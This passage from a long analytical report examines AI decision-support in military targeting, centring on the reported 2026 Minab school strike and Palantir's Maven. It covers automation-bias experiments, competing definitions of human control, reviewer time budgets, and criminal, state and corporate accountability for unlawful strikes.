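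Officials familiar with the internal inquiry, who spoke to Bloomberg months later, accept that there was a database error but add that some people at Central Command relied too much on Maven's AI. Some of those people expected it to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence, though it is unclear why. Palantir replied that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies" and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. Two people familiar with its contracts agreed that the government is mainly responsible for the data, but said that users' understanding of a tool often comes to differ from the contract.

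Palantir's denial and the officials' complaint can both be true, because the denial concerns Maven's purpose and the complaint concerns what staff believed about it. A reviewer who believes the software has already checked a record's age would take the absence of a warning as a sign that the record is current. Just Security raises the unproven possibility that Maven, if it took in old target codes without verification, "laundered" the old error into the strike plan by making it look like the product of analysis. A printed list with an official heading might have had the same effect, but on fewer targets.

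The remaining explanation is that leaders chose speed and accepted the risk. The dismissed alerts and the decision to leave out the civilian-harm staff both suggest this. Allam (*The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties*, ProPublica, 2026) reported that the Pentagon's 2022 strategy called for real-time mapping of civilians before an attack, and that the Trump administration ended the programme in 2025. Current and former officials told her that the policies would almost certainly have reduced civilian casualties.

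This explanation is incomplete, however, because the Pentagon also missed the school when it was better staffed. The entry had been wrong since 2016, under three presidents, including while the Biden administration was building up civilian protection. Wes Bryant, who joined the Pentagon's civilian protection office in 2024, told AP that people there knew the no-strike list was out of date.

All three explanations describe something real, so it is more useful to ask what would have stopped the missile. A link between the analyst's tool and MIDB probably would have, and a Maven function that compared each record with recent images might have. Commanders had neither in February 2026 and could not have built them that week. But they could have held back every fixed target with an expired record until an analyst had looked at it. This required no new software, though it would have shortened the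 first day's target list.

If CNN's sources are right, the decision to proceed despite the alerts matters most. Adil Haque, a law professor at Rutgers, called it "inexcusable", according to Common Dreams. The software still contributed, because staff compiling the list by hand might not have got through 1,000 targets in the time. Some buildings would then have waited for a later day and perhaps a newer photograph. But the evidence about the alerts comes from three anonymous people, and no commander's account has appeared.

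The Pentagon's own report could settle much of this. Cohen reports in *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* that the investigator, a general from outside Central Command, submitted findings in April. Cohen's sources said the Pentagon had not asked the Defense Intelligence Agency for the full review of imagery and intelligence that normally follows a noteworthy strike. A US official answered that the investigation was meant to replace that review. Central Command also limited access to the interview material to a handful of officers, so commanders still launching strikes on Iran could not learn from it.

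Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026) cited a Bloomberg story that the report would not be published until after the 3 November elections at the earliest. On 22 November, 72news.ru's *Хуситы атаковали нефтеперерабатывающий завод в Саудовской Аравии* (2026), drawing on The Atlantic, still described the causes of the strike as undisclosed. By then, UN investigators had concluded that the failure to verify the target "went beyond negligence", a finding that concerns accountability for the strike.

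### Software that rules targets out

Military software mostly searches for things to attack, but similar methods can search for reasons to take a target off the list. Palantir added some of this ability to Maven after Minab. A person familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that Maven can now re-review the intelligence behind a target, identify factors that would disqualify it, and flag inconsistencies that human reviewers may have missed. The person said it has already caught some anomalies. That statement is the only public evidence that the checks work, and it gives no figures for anomalies caught, false alarms or missed errors.

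The Decoder describes a simpler idea from targeting experts, which would automatically compare each target with public services such as Google Maps. This would have flagged the school in Minab. Maps are patchy in many war zones. An enemy could also label a barracks as a school, but if a match only sends the file to an analyst for another look, the false label wastes some of the analyst's time and doesn't protect the barracks once the analyst identifies it.

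Mistaken flags do much less harm when software checks a target list for protected sites than when it lists suspected fighters, because they only delay a strike, whereas wrongly flagging a person can lead to that person's death. Suppose that 5 of 1,000 targets are really schools or clinics, and that the software catches 80 percent of these and wrongly flags 5 percent of the genuine military targets. It flags 4 protected sites and about 50 military ones. Most of the flags are mistakes, but at half an hour each an analyst can review all 54 in 27 hours, compared with 500 hours for the full list.

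The fifth protected site is still on the list, and it is more likely to be struck than before if everyone treats unflagged targets as cleared. Suppose human review alone would have caught three of the five, leaving two. If people keep reviewing just as carefully, and their mistakes are unrelated to the software's, the expected number left falls to 0.4. If they rely on the software and stop reviewing, one is left, which is still better than having no software. But if the software catches only 40 percent and people stop reviewing, three are left, one more than with human review alone. The extreme case was Maven, where people relied on a checking function that didn't exist and so caught nothing.

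Similarly, no-strike lists help only if someone keeps them current, and Bryant says that the cuts to the civilian protection office stopped its work on updating them. A program that compares targets with an outdated list will report few conflicts.

Better detection would not have been enough in Minab. Besides the analyst's note, CNN reported that a separate surveillance tool had detected changes to the compound, though the two accounts may describe the same event. The finding never reached the main database, and commanders set aside the alerts that did reach them. Any new detection tool will fail in the same way if ignoring a warning is easier than acting on it.

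A stricter design would automatically drop a fixed target from the strike list when its imagery passes a certain age, and restore it only when a named officer looks at a new picture or records a reason for going ahead without one. Change-detection software could also run on every fixed target in the last two days, instead of waiting for a reviewer to suspect a change. The program could delay a lawful attack, and commanders will object that it could block one, but an officer could override it in a minute and there would be a record of who did so.

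Now that Maven reportedly has the re-checking function, the United States would find it hard to argue that running it before a strike on a fixed building is not feasible. The Pentagon could measure at little expense how much protection the function gives. Testers could put several hundred known schools, clinics and mosques on a practice target list under false military labels, some with old photographs, and count how many the software flags and how many the reviewers then remove. They should leave out Minab, because the software's makers will presumably have made sure it flags that site.

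## Human control: when an approval is a decision

Distinction, proportionality and precautions all assume that somebody can look at a proposed strike and reject it. Armed forces that use AI in targeting say that somebody can. Admiral Cooper wrote in March 2026 that "humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot". *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco 2026), a study of AI in military decision-making, opens with his promise. Any officer who clicks "approve" formally keeps it, but the approval is a decision only if the officer could have decided otherwise.

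### What a person needs in order to decide

A person controls a use of force if four conditions hold. They have the relevant information, including whatever counts against the strike. They have time to examine it. They understand the recommendation well enough to see where it might be wrong, which includes knowing, for instance, that a label dates from 2013 or that a score rests on phone contacts, but doesn't require following the mathematics. And they can refuse, or ask for more work, without suffering for it.

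Any of the four can be missing while the others are present. An officer with a complete file and enough time still lacks control if a superior questions a drop in the day's total. The Israeli officers who described 20-second checks lacked time, and said they were also under pressure to find more targets.

How much time a person needs to decide depends on the other three conditions. In 2004 Nick Ellison, an American squad leader on patrol in Kirkuk, Iraq, saw two young men firing a machine gun from a car. Ellison made eye contact with one of them, saw panic, and ordered the squad to hold fire. The men were a bridegroom's brothers, shooting in celebration. According to Military Times, a human rights commission of the US Congress opened a hearing on military AI with this story in September 2026. Ellison had only moments, but could see the men, knew what their faces suggested, and had the authority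 to stop.

People with control can still be wrong. In *We Shot the Wrong People* (Ramos, 2026), a former US Army Ranger platoon leader describes a battle in Afghanistan in August 2009. Radio intercepts indicated that the enemy was closing in, snipers with high-powered scopes reported movement, and a machine-gun team confirmed it. Ramos authorised them to fire, they hit the wrong location, and two Rangers were wounded. Ramos told the commander at once that it had been "my decision and my responsibility", and it plainly was. Conversely, an officer who approves a hundred recommendations without reading them has not exercised control, even if every recommendation was correct.

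### Three positions around a loop

Discussions of military AI usually sort systems by the person's role. With a human "in the loop", a person must approve each attack. With a human "on the loop", the system acts and a person can stop it. With a human "out of the loop", nobody does either. Writers don't always use the terms this way. Lushenko (2026), in *AI, trust, and the war room*, applies "on the loop" to people who supervise an algorithm's recommendations, a role most writers would call "in the loop".

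The labels show little more than that a person is present at one point in the process. They don't distinguish an officer who spends an hour on a file from one who spends ten seconds. *Beyond Killer Robots* (2026), a study of public attitudes in nine countries, replaces the three labels with a scale, running from systems that offer options a person can accept or reject to systems that act without authorisation. It adds that time pressure may make oversight "more formal than meaningful", and a system's place on the scale doesn't show whether that has happened. Anna Mysyshyn, a Ukrainian researcher on AI governance, likewise told the congressional commission, "The approval button alone does not demonstrate the control."

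The labels also leave out decisions that people make before anything reaches the screen. Suppose software sorts 10,000 candidates and shows an officer the top 1,000. The officer is in the loop for each of the 1,000 but has no say over the other 9,000 or over whether a depot ranks above a radar. War on the Rocks calls this the "triage trap". The person who sets the score at which a man in Gaza becomes a potential target may influence more strikes than any reviewer, but fits none of the three categories.

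Lushenko quotes a much better account of supervision from the scholar Schwarz. Schwarz says a supervisor needs adequate information about the target, the system and the context; a predictable and properly tested system; training; and a chance to intervene in time. Only these conditions make the description useful, so it doesn't need the word "loop".

### The official wordings

The main American text is Directive 3000.09, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It requires autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to be designed to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

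The 2023 text of the directive contains no general requirement for a human in the loop, though people often cite it as if it did. A weapon may select and attack targets by itself if senior officials, including the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, approve it before development and again before the military fields it. Some weapons don't need that review, such as supervised defences that shoot down missiles aimed at a base or a crewed ship. The word "appropriate" allows the amount of human judgment to vary with the situation, so for a defensive battery it may consist of deciding when to switch it on. The duty applies first to the weapon's design, which must leave room for judgment. A separate clause requires the people who use the weapon to act with appropriate care and within the law of war.

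Some of the directive's requirements are concrete. Trained operators must find the interface easy to understand, with clear feedback on what the system is doing and clear procedures for turning its functions on and off. Relevant personnel must be able to audit the technology and its data sources. These would also be good rules for software that proposes targets, but the directive excludes systems "that are not weapon systems". Rosen and Anderson-Samways, in *AI Decision Support Systems*, criticise this gap and blame a "flawed presumption" that decision support leaves human judgment intact. Oddly, software that recommends a thousand buildings as targets for ordinary missiles is exempt from interface rules that apply to a weapon choosing between two ships. The Pentagon's 2020 ethical principles for AI do cover such software and call for "appropriate levels of judgment and care", but they don't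 specify how to measure either.

Many campaigners and governments prefer the phrase "meaningful human control". According to Lushenko, the American wording emphasises a commander's capacity to weigh the merits and limits of using a technology, while "meaningful human control" concerns the time and place of specific operations. The difference would matter in a case like Minab. A general who considers Maven's strengths and weaknesses and authorises it for the first day of a war has exercised judgment about a tool. Someone who asks for control over each attack will want to know who looked at the building. Lushenko adds that officials use the two phrases interchangeably in practice, and that nobody is sure how to measure either. The campaign group Article 36, which Drinkall cites, accepted in 2016 that "meaningful" still needed a definition. Drinkall suggests looking first for deliberation, since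 nobody can control a decision they haven't thought about.

The British Ministry of Defence combines the two approaches. In a 2024 document that Lushenko quotes, it asked developers and users to consider meaningful human control at every stage of a system's life and achieve it through "context-appropriate human involvement". This usefully includes the people who choose the training data and set the thresholds. But a ministry can consider human control at every stage and still decide each time that little is appropriate.

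The ICRC's 2021 position on autonomous weapons is the most specific, because it describes control through limits that an outsider could check. It would ban autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that attack people, and limit the rest by type of target, duration, area and scale of use. It would also require effective human supervision, with the ability to intervene and deactivate the weapon. However, the position covers weapons, and its limit on area of operation cannot apply to a list of buildings recommended as targets.

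Decision support falls under the *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*, a non-binding American initiative that nearly 60 countries had endorsed by October 2024. Endorsing states agree to train people who use or approve military AI so that they understand its limits and reduce the risk of automation bias. Researchers have begun to test whether training can do that.

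### Experiments on automation bias

Algorithm aversion, the opposite of automation bias, is the rejection of good advice because it came from a machine. The crew of the *Vincennes* made that mistake when they disbelieved a correct computer. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) describes cases in which people relied on the machine too much. In 2003 Patriot air-defence batteries were involved in two accidents that killed three people, partly because automated identification failed and partly because the units routinely relied on the automatic settings.

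Their own experiment surveyed 9,000 adults, 1,000 in each of nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile and could change their answer after advice from an AI or a human analyst. People with the least background in AI were slightly averse to it. Those with a little knowledge relied on it too much, and the effect levelled off among the most knowledgeable. Only 25 of the 9,000 answered both quiz questions about AI correctly, so even the most knowledgeable group included few experts.

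Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin repeated the experiment in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy (*What is Human in Judgment?*, 2026). They compared the cadets with 702 people from the first survey who were also under 26 and had been to university. Participants learned to tell the two sides' aircraft apart by wing taper, wingtip shape and tail. After five practice rounds they judged ten pictures, with 10 or 7 seconds for each and some features hidden. They answered, received advice, and could then change their answer. The researchers described some advisers as thoroughly tested and others as still in testing, and made half of the advice wrong.

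In the easier rounds with AI advice, cadets followed wrong advice in 3.9 percent of trials and civilians in 9.0 percent. The two groups rejected correct advice at almost the same rate, 44.4 percent for cadets and 45.1 percent for civilians. Taken at face value, this means that military training halves the bias toward following wrong advice but does nothing about the bias toward rejecting correct advice, which is a much larger problem.

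The second pair of figures probably doesn't mean that, because the analysis seems to include nearly all the trials with AI advice, even those in which the advice matched the cadet's first answer. If 236 cadets each did five easy rounds, and four rounds in nine came with AI advice, there should be about 524 such trials, and the analysis has 516. A cadet who answered correctly, got advice that agreed and kept the answer would then count as having rejected correct advice. The same mixing of trials makes the rates for wrong advice look too low. In the researchers' statistical model, the chance of following the AI when it was wrong is 8.3 percent for cadets and 18.2 percent for civilians.

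The cadets' advantage remains after this correction, but its cause is uncertain. The civilians got 52 percent of the practice pictures right, about what guessing would achieve, while the cadets got 77 percent. Someone who is guessing has good reason to take advice. The researchers still found a gap after controlling for practice scores, though the cadets may also have cared more about telling enemy aircraft from friendly ones. The cadets did respond to how the adviser was described. They switched their answers almost twice as often for one described as thoroughly tested, and it made little difference whether it was a human or an AI. That is sensible if the description is true, but it also means that a vendor's or commander's assurances about a system can change what people approve.

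*Black Box Warfare* (2026), published in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution*, describes a larger study, with two experiments involving 2,015 serving members of the Israeli military. It is evidently the work that Shereshevsky summarised. The researchers reconstructed the interface and functions of a real targeting system and asked participants to decide on strikes. They found the reluctance to follow software that Shereshevsky described, and also that explanations in the interface led participants to evaluate the advice more thoughtfully. A reader who summarised the article's tables in a comment under Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026) reports that participants who felt more vengeful towards the enemy approved more strikes. If so, a reviewer's state of mind can affect approvals as much as the source of the advice does.

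An explanation that makes people readier to approve a strike helps if the recommendation is right but may do harm if it is wrong. Kahn and colleagues cite research showing that simplistic or hard-to-follow explanations can increase misplaced trust, especially among people who know little about AI. Designs that make users verify the output work better.

Lushenko studied more senior people, officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges, most of them between 36 and 55. In October 2023 they rated their trust in AI systems that varied at random in features such as precision, purpose, expected casualties and regulation. On a scale from 0 to 1, average trust was 0.70 for the most precise systems and 0.59 for moderately precise ones. The officers also trusted AI more when it gathered intelligence than when it carried out strikes, when a human kept some control, and when international rules governed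 it. These preferences are reasonable, but a questionnaire about trust can't show how the same officers would treat a file after reviewing hundreds of others in one shift.

*The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts*, by Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues, reports an Australian experiment that comes closer to the act of shooting. In it, 81 students of the defence force academy played a gunner protecting colleagues at a checkpoint. On video, a person produced a weapon or a harmless object, with a correct AI label, a wrong one or none. The labels made no significant difference, even after the researchers blurred the pictures to make the labels more useful.

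The students' decisions about an unusually shaped camera make that finding less reassuring about automation bias. In clear pictures, the estimated chance of a correct decision was about 94 percent when the person held a rifle and 32 percent when the person held the camera. Most students shot the person holding the camera, and a correct label didn't stop them. They were also confident in their mistakes. People who ignore a machine's wrong labels may also ignore correct ones that could save a life.

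Not every study finds such independence. In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, participants in a simulated drone war classified ambiguous images as enemies or civilians, received an AI agent's opinion, and then chose whether to fire a missile. They didn't know that the opinions were random and, as the title indicates, trusted them too much. The researchers wanted the decisions to feel grave and did not try to reproduce real target identification.

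### How far the tasks resemble targeting

The experiments with military participants are good evidence that soldiers do not automatically obey a computer. They are weaker evidence about targeting staff, and several differences between the experiments and real targeting work suggest that real reviewers would defer to the computer more than the participants did.

In the aircraft experiments, people committed to an answer before they heard the advice, so they had a view to defend. Targeting software usually presents its recommendation first. Half of the advice in the cadet study was wrong, whereas a system in daily use may be right nearly every time. Kahn and colleagues cite a review which found that people make more automation-bias errors with an aid that is always highly accurate than with one whose accuracy varies. A reviewer who has seen 200 good recommendations in a row has learned to see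 checking as a waste of time, even though it may be needed in one case out of 200.

The design always prompted the cadets, so they also could not make what psychologists call an error of omission, which is failing to act because the machine gave no warning. Yet that was the error at Minab, if Bloomberg's sources are right that some staff expected Maven to flag old intelligence.

The participants also had no superior demanding more targets. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that orders to trust AI more than its accuracy warrants would cause harm even if operators had no bias. They think early reports that Israeli operators had only seconds to decide were probably wrong, and that the approvals reflected the level of confidence commanders had accepted. The officers who spoke to +972 Magazine would dispute that the reports were wrong. On either account, though, the problem was in the army's orders,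 and experiments on individual judgment would not have revealed it.

### A time budget

War on the Rocks calculates about 86 seconds for each decision by dividing 24 hours by the 1,000 strikes reported on the first day in Iran. This assumes that one person decided on every target in turn, around the clock. Staffs work in parallel, and a fixed target can go through review weeks earlier, so the figure is a better measure of the pace of strikes than of the scrutiny each target received.

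A more useful calculation starts with the reviewers' available time. If 20 reviewers each work 12 hours on a list of 1,000 targets, they have 240 hours in total, or 14.4 minutes per target. The table shows how other arrangements reduce that time.

| Arrangement | Time per target |
|---|---|
| 20 reviewers, 12 hours, one reviewer per target | 14.4 minutes |
| The same, with two reviewers per target | 7.2 minutes each |
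| The same as the first row, with 3,000 candidates | 4.8 minutes |
| One commander who signs all 1,000 in 12 hours | 43 seconds |

Fourteen minutes is enough to read a short file and look at a picture, but it is less than half the time of the half-hour check imagined for Minab. At half an hour per target, the 20 reviewers could check 480 targets in a day. The other 520 would have to wait or go ahead with a less thorough review.

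The last row affects the promise that a human makes the final decision. The person who signs has 43 seconds and so has to rely on the staff. This is not improper, since commanders have always relied on staff, but the signature then adds authority to the reviewers' work without checking it. The degree of human control therefore depends on what the reviewers do in their 14.4 minutes.

Adding reviewers helps less than it seems to if they all read the same file, as they did at Minab. Suppose 50 of the 1,000 targets are wrong. For 30 of these, something in the file reveals the mistake, and each reviewer has an 80 percent chance of spotting it. For the other 20, the mistake is in the database entry from which the file was made, so the file looks correct. One reviewer would leave 26 wrong targets on the list. Three reviewers in succession would leave about 20, and adding more would not help, because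 those targets were checked only when somebody last updated the database.

If the second and third reviewers are replaced by one person who never opens the file, works only from new imagery and local maps, and spots 60 percent of the mistakes of either kind, the two remaining reviewers together leave about 10 wrong targets. That is half as many as three people who read the same file. Ramos's battle shows that this problem existed before databases. The snipers and the machine-gunners seemed to be separate sources, but perhaps they had all heard that the enemy was coming and saw what they expected. Ramos believes that software able to merge sensor feeds and flag contradictions might have changed the outcome, but still argues against letting a machine make the decision in close combat.

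### Where the saved time goes

The argument that AI strengthens human control rests on dividing work between people and machines. In *Prediction and Judgment*, Goldfarb and Lindsay argue that machine learning makes statistical prediction cheaper and so makes its complements, good data and clear judgment, more valuable. Perry World House's *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* describes how, "in a perfect world", people would hand the technical detail to the system and spend more of their time on higher-level choices, such as whether an attack complies with the law. The Israeli military similarly told the Washington Post, in a report that the NZ Herald carried, that its own tools had made a human-led process more accurate.

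The opposing argument is that armies buy the software to go faster. *Meaningful Human Command* (2026) states that direct human control cancels the speed advantage that makes AI attractive. War on the Rocks adds that questioning a machine's reasoning can use up the time the machine saved. An officer who has to understand why the software ranked a warehouse ninth may take longer to decide than one working without the ranking.

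Both arguments can be right about the same software. Suppose that, of the 14.4 minutes per target in the time budget, a reviewer spends 9 gathering images and coordinates and 5.4 thinking about them. Software cuts the gathering to 1 minute. If the list stays at 1,000 targets, the reviewer now has 13.4 minutes to think, about two and a half times as many as before. If the list grows to 2,250, the thinking time is back at 5.4 minutes. If it grows further, each target gets less human thought than it did before the software. The same happens if the list stays at 1,000 and the command cuts enough reviewers.

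The economic argument is sound as far as it goes, but militaries don't have to use more human judgment just because it has become more valuable. The 18th Airborne Corps used its gains mostly to reduce the number of people needed, with 20 doing work that had needed 2,000. In Iran the Pentagon used them largely to work faster. The technology didn't force either choice, and a command that wanted better scrutiny could use the same product with more people and more time.

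*Meaningful Human Command* proposes to settle the conflict by having people set the mission and its limits and leave execution to the lowest possible level, as good commanders already do with subordinates. This works for some targets. An officer who has decided that every mobile missile launcher in a stretch of empty desert is a target has made most of the important judgments, and looking at each launcher adds little. It works badly where each case depends on its own facts, as with suspected fighters at home or old buildings in a town. A general order could not have established, for example, that one building in Minab had become a school.

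### Redesigning the review

War on the Rocks argues that Western militaries can't keep their current form of oversight at machine speed and should redesign it, probably by trusting the technology more than governments are now comfortable with. The available proposals differ in which of the four conditions they improve.

Reviewers can manage the shortage of time by spending longer on harder targets. In the example, they could give 800 routine targets 6 minutes each and the 200 hardest ones 48 minutes each, and use only 240 hours. The danger is that a wrong target may be sorted as routine. A fixed building with an old, confirmed military label looks routine, so the Minab school would very likely have received the short check. It is safer to sort targets by the age of the imagery and the distance to the nearest homes than by confidence in the label. Reviewers should also give the long check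 to a random 20 of the 800, which adds 14 hours. If 5 percent of the routine targets were wrong, reviewers would have a 64 percent chance of finding at least one, assuming the long check exposes any error. Targets that may soon fire or disappear would need a shorter minimum review time, or none.

A second small change, drawn from the experiments, would have reviewers record their own view of a target before the software shows its score. They could then compare their view with the recommendation, and any disagreement would be on record. This would take longer than reacting to a score, so a command might reserve it for the longer queue.

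Devil's-advocate checks improve the information reviewers have. The red-team software proposed in War on the Rocks could run on every recommendation, not only on legal memos. It would have to draw on sources that the recommending system does not use, or it would share that system's mistakes. If it flags every one of 1,000 targets, reviewers will soon dismiss the warnings unread, much as people close pop-up windows. It should probably flag a target only when it can attach evidence, such as a photograph or a map entry, for the reviewer to judge.

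Refusal rates can help show whether human review works, but a low rate alone is ambiguous. Reviewers who reject 2 percent of targets may have an excellent list or may not be looking. Planting known mistakes among practice files resolves the ambiguity. Suppose reviewers refuse 20 of 1,000 real targets, all for good reason. If they also catch 40 of 50 planted mistakes, they are finding about 80 percent of mistakes, so the list probably had 25 wrong targets and 5 remain. If they catch only 10 of the 50, they are finding about 20 percent, so the list probably had about 100 wrong targets and 80 remain. These estimates are reliable only if the planted mistakes are about as hard to spot as the real ones.

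Commanders should not turn the refusal rate into a quota, since staff would then reject a few harmless files each day to meet it. But they could record what happens after a refusal, including how often a superior overrules it and why. If superiors return every refusal within the hour with an order to look again, reviewers don't have the power to refuse, even if the manual grants it.

Other proposals concern the organisation around the reviewer. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, recommends that units appoint responsible-AI officers to document system flaws and user mistakes, modelled on the services' existing accident reports. At the congressional hearing, Mysyshyn asked for tests under realistic time pressure, including tests of whether operators can interrupt the system. Joseph Chapa, a former officer who studies military ethics, called for special training for people who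 work with targeting and intelligence systems, and warned that small changes in the input to statistical AI can produce very different output. A reviewer who knows this could change a minor detail in a doubtful file and run it again to see whether the recommendation changes.

The simplest measure is to limit the number of strikes to what reviewers can properly check. A command that can properly check 480 fixed targets a day would approve no more than 480, and a senior officer who wanted to exceed that limit would have to sign for the excess and give a reason. Commanders already plan around the aircraft, tankers and bombs they have, and they could plan around reviewers' hours in the same way.

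## Legal accountability: who answers for an unlawful strike

If an officer signed for an unlawful strike, investigators know whom to question first, but who is held responsible depends on the kind of accountability. A court may convict the people who committed a war crime, or their commander for failing to prevent or punish it. The state may owe compensation, and companies that supplied weapons or software may also be liable. *Countering the “Humans vs. AWS” Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps* (Bo, 2025) reports that nobody had yet prosecuted a war crime committed with an AI-enabled targeting system, so lawyers have to reason from treaties and older cases.

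### What a prosecutor must prove

The Rome Statute makes it a war crime to direct attacks intentionally against civilians or civilian objects. Under Article 30, the accused must have acted with intent and knowledge. They must have meant to do what they did, and either meant to cause the harm or known it would happen "in the ordinary course of events".

Suppose a US officer approved the strike on the Minab school because the file led the officer to believe that the building belonged to the Revolutionary Guard's navy. Article 32 allows a defence of mistake of fact when the mistake means that the accused lacked the required intent or knowledge. In *Criminal Accountability for AI-Generated War Crimes*, Scharf and Bazzy (2026) treat the issue as whether an operator who relied on faulty AI output made a reasonable mistake. But the word "reasonable" does not appear in Article 32, so even a careless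 mistake could be a defence if the judges believe that the officer really made it. They would be less likely to believe this if a warning on the screen had said that the record was out of date. Chatham House, a British think tank, likewise sees limited scope for convicting people who don't know that their weapon mistakes civilians for military targets.

Failing to verify a target violates Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, but neither the protocol nor the Rome Statute makes that failure a war crime (Bo 2022, *Three Individual Criminal Responsibility Gaps with Autonomous Weapon Systems*). Holding people criminally responsible for failing to act is also difficult, because both treaties define these crimes as actions, such as "launching" or "directing" an attack. The protocol does require states to suppress grave breaches, its most serious violations, that result from a failure to act. The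 drafters of the Rome Statute deleted a provision on omissions, and scholars disagree about what that implies. The issue will come up more often as software takes over the work and leaves people as supervisors, whose most serious mistakes are failures to intervene.

### Relying on software with a known error rate

Recklessness lies between intent and carelessness. A reckless person knowingly takes a serious risk. Suppose an intelligence officer knows that one name in ten on a software-generated list is wrong, checks only that the voice on the phone is male, and approves a strike that kills a baker. The officer thought the man was 90 percent likely to be a fighter but did not know that a civilian would die, so the Rome Statute would probably not support a conviction. Additional Protocol I might, because lawyers have interpreted its word "wilful" to include recklessness. Israel and the United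 States have joined neither treaty, but the International Criminal Court (ICC) asserts jurisdiction over Gaza because Palestine has joined the Rome Statute.

Lawyers dispute how strict the ICC's standard is, and both sides cite the court's 2014 conviction of Germain Katanga, a Congolese militia leader, as an accessory to an attack on the village of Bogoro. Justice in Conflict's *Algorithms, Automation and Accountability* (2025) reads the judgment as confirming that foreseeing a harmful result and accepting the risk is not enough. Scharf and Bazzy treat the judgment as a starting point for a more flexible standard, since the court punished Katanga for knowingly contributing to a group's crimes without carrying them out. The first reading fits targeting mistakes better, because Katanga knew that the militia he helped meant to attack civilians, whereas a targeting cell that trusts bad software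 has no such plan.

The risk of at least one mistaken strike grows with the number of strikes a person is responsible for. If one name in ten is wrong and the errors are independent, an officer who approves 100 strikes has a more than 99.99 percent chance of approving at least one against the wrong person. Whoever released Lavender's list for general use, knowing the result of the sample check, could be even more certain that it would lead to such a strike. This is a good reason for prosecutors to look first at the officers who authorise a system, and then at those who approve single strikes.

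Defence lawyers would object that every commander of a long air campaign knows some strikes will kill civilians by mistake, so treating statistical certainty as intent would make them all criminals. A court would probably have to ask whether the commander could easily have prevented many of the errors and chose not to. That is a sensible test, but it is a test of recklessness, which the Rome Statute, as the ICC has interpreted it, does not include.

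Even a lower standard would not cover everyone, because an officer who thoroughly trusts the software does not see a risk and so cannot accept one. The Asser Institute's *Autonomous weapons and the responsibility gap in the ICC Statute* summarises an article in which Bo finds that such a standard would still fail in most cases where humans and machines work together, because the machine changes what people perceive.

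National military law can go further and punish negligence. Under Article 92 of the US Uniform Code of Military Justice, service members who neglect their duties commit dereliction of duty, even if they intended no harm. A reviewer who approved a hundred target files without reading them could face that charge. American prosecutors have rarely, if ever, brought it over a mistaken airstrike.

### Commanders and "digital subordinates"

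Command responsibility is easier to prove in one respect, because military commanders need not have known of the crimes. Article 28 of the Rome Statute makes them liable for crimes by forces under their effective control if they knew, or should have known (a negligence standard), of the crimes and failed to take reasonable measures to prevent or punish them. Civilian superiors, such as defence ministers, are liable only if they knew or consciously disregarded information that clearly indicated the crimes.

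Command responsibility requires that a subordinate committed a crime. If the reviewer made an honest mistake, there was no crime for the commander to prevent or punish. Rethinking SLIC, a legal blog, describes the same obstacle for autonomous weapons, since a robot cannot form criminal intent.

Scharf and Bazzy propose that courts treat targeting software as a "digital subordinate". A commander would have to monitor its work, question its recommendations, and make sure that developers had tested it and corrected its biases. The people responsible would be punished, and they could include developers and procurement officers, who also exercise a kind of command over the system. This would apply the negligence standard to the choices that matter most, and commanders could no longer protect themselves by learning as little as possible about the software.

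The proposal fits poorly with the text of the statute. Article 22 requires judges to interpret crimes strictly and forbids them to extend a definition by analogy, and calling software a subordinate is an analogy. A programmer in another country also lacks the "effective control" over soldiers that Article 28 requires. Legislators could adopt the idea, and armed forces could already write it into their regulations, but an international court would probably reject it.

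### The state and its suppliers

A state is responsible for a strike that is attributable to it and breaches one of its obligations. Armed forces are organs of the state, so attribution is rarely in doubt. Nobody has to prove what any particular officer knew, so state responsibility covers failures to verify a target, which criminal law mostly leaves out. AI also changes it less than other forms of legal accountability, because a government cannot excuse itself by blaming software that its own forces chose to use. *State responsibility in relation to military applications of artificial intelligence* describes individual and state responsibility as complementary.

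Finding a court is difficult because the International Court of Justice can hear a case only if both states have accepted its jurisdiction. Iran sued there after the USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, and in 1996 the United States agreed to pay $61.8 million for the 248 Iranians killed, without accepting legal responsibility. Iran had based the court's jurisdiction partly on a 1955 treaty of friendship. The United States has since left that treaty, so Iran has no obvious way to bring the Minab strike before the court.

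Companies are even harder to prosecute. *Of Code and Consequence* recounts that states considered giving the ICC jurisdiction over companies but rejected the idea, partly because many national legal systems didn't recognize corporate crime. Executives can still face trial as individuals. In the Zyklon B case of 1946, a British military court convicted two men who knew that the poison gas their firm supplied to the SS was for killing people. The Rome Statute has a stricter test for aiding a crime, requiring that the helper acted "for the purpose of facilitating" it. A firm that sells mapping software to an army has no such purpose, and it normally doesn't know which strikes will be unlawful.

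A supplier's knowledge may change because its work continues during the war. *The military AI industry’s involvement in armed conflict* (2026), from the Stockholm research institute SIPRI, expects many AI products to need constant monitoring and updating by their makers, and some armed forces to depend on the makers' advice. A bomb manufacturer seldom learns what happened to a particular bomb, but an engineer who updates a targeting system every fortnight may read its error reports. After several reports of misidentified civilians, that engineer could hardly claim ignorance.

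In American civil courts, suppliers have strong protection. Relatives of the *Vincennes* victims sued both the government and the companies that had built the ship's combat system, Aegis. In *Koohi v. United States* (1992), a federal appeals court dismissed the claims against the government because Congress had exempted wartime combat activities from such suits, and it applied the same reasoning to the contractors. Palantir would presumably invoke this case if families from Minab sued.

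Some governments hope that suppliers will build compliance into the software. Bruun and Goussac (2026), in *Collaboration without over-reliance*, warn that states may come to depend on industry to make military AI "lawful by design" even though the states still bear the legal duties. A company's usage rules are not a dependable limit either. OpenAI banned military uses of its models until 2024, when it replaced the ban with a narrower one (Contrario ICL, *Code of War*, 2026).

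### The responsibility gap

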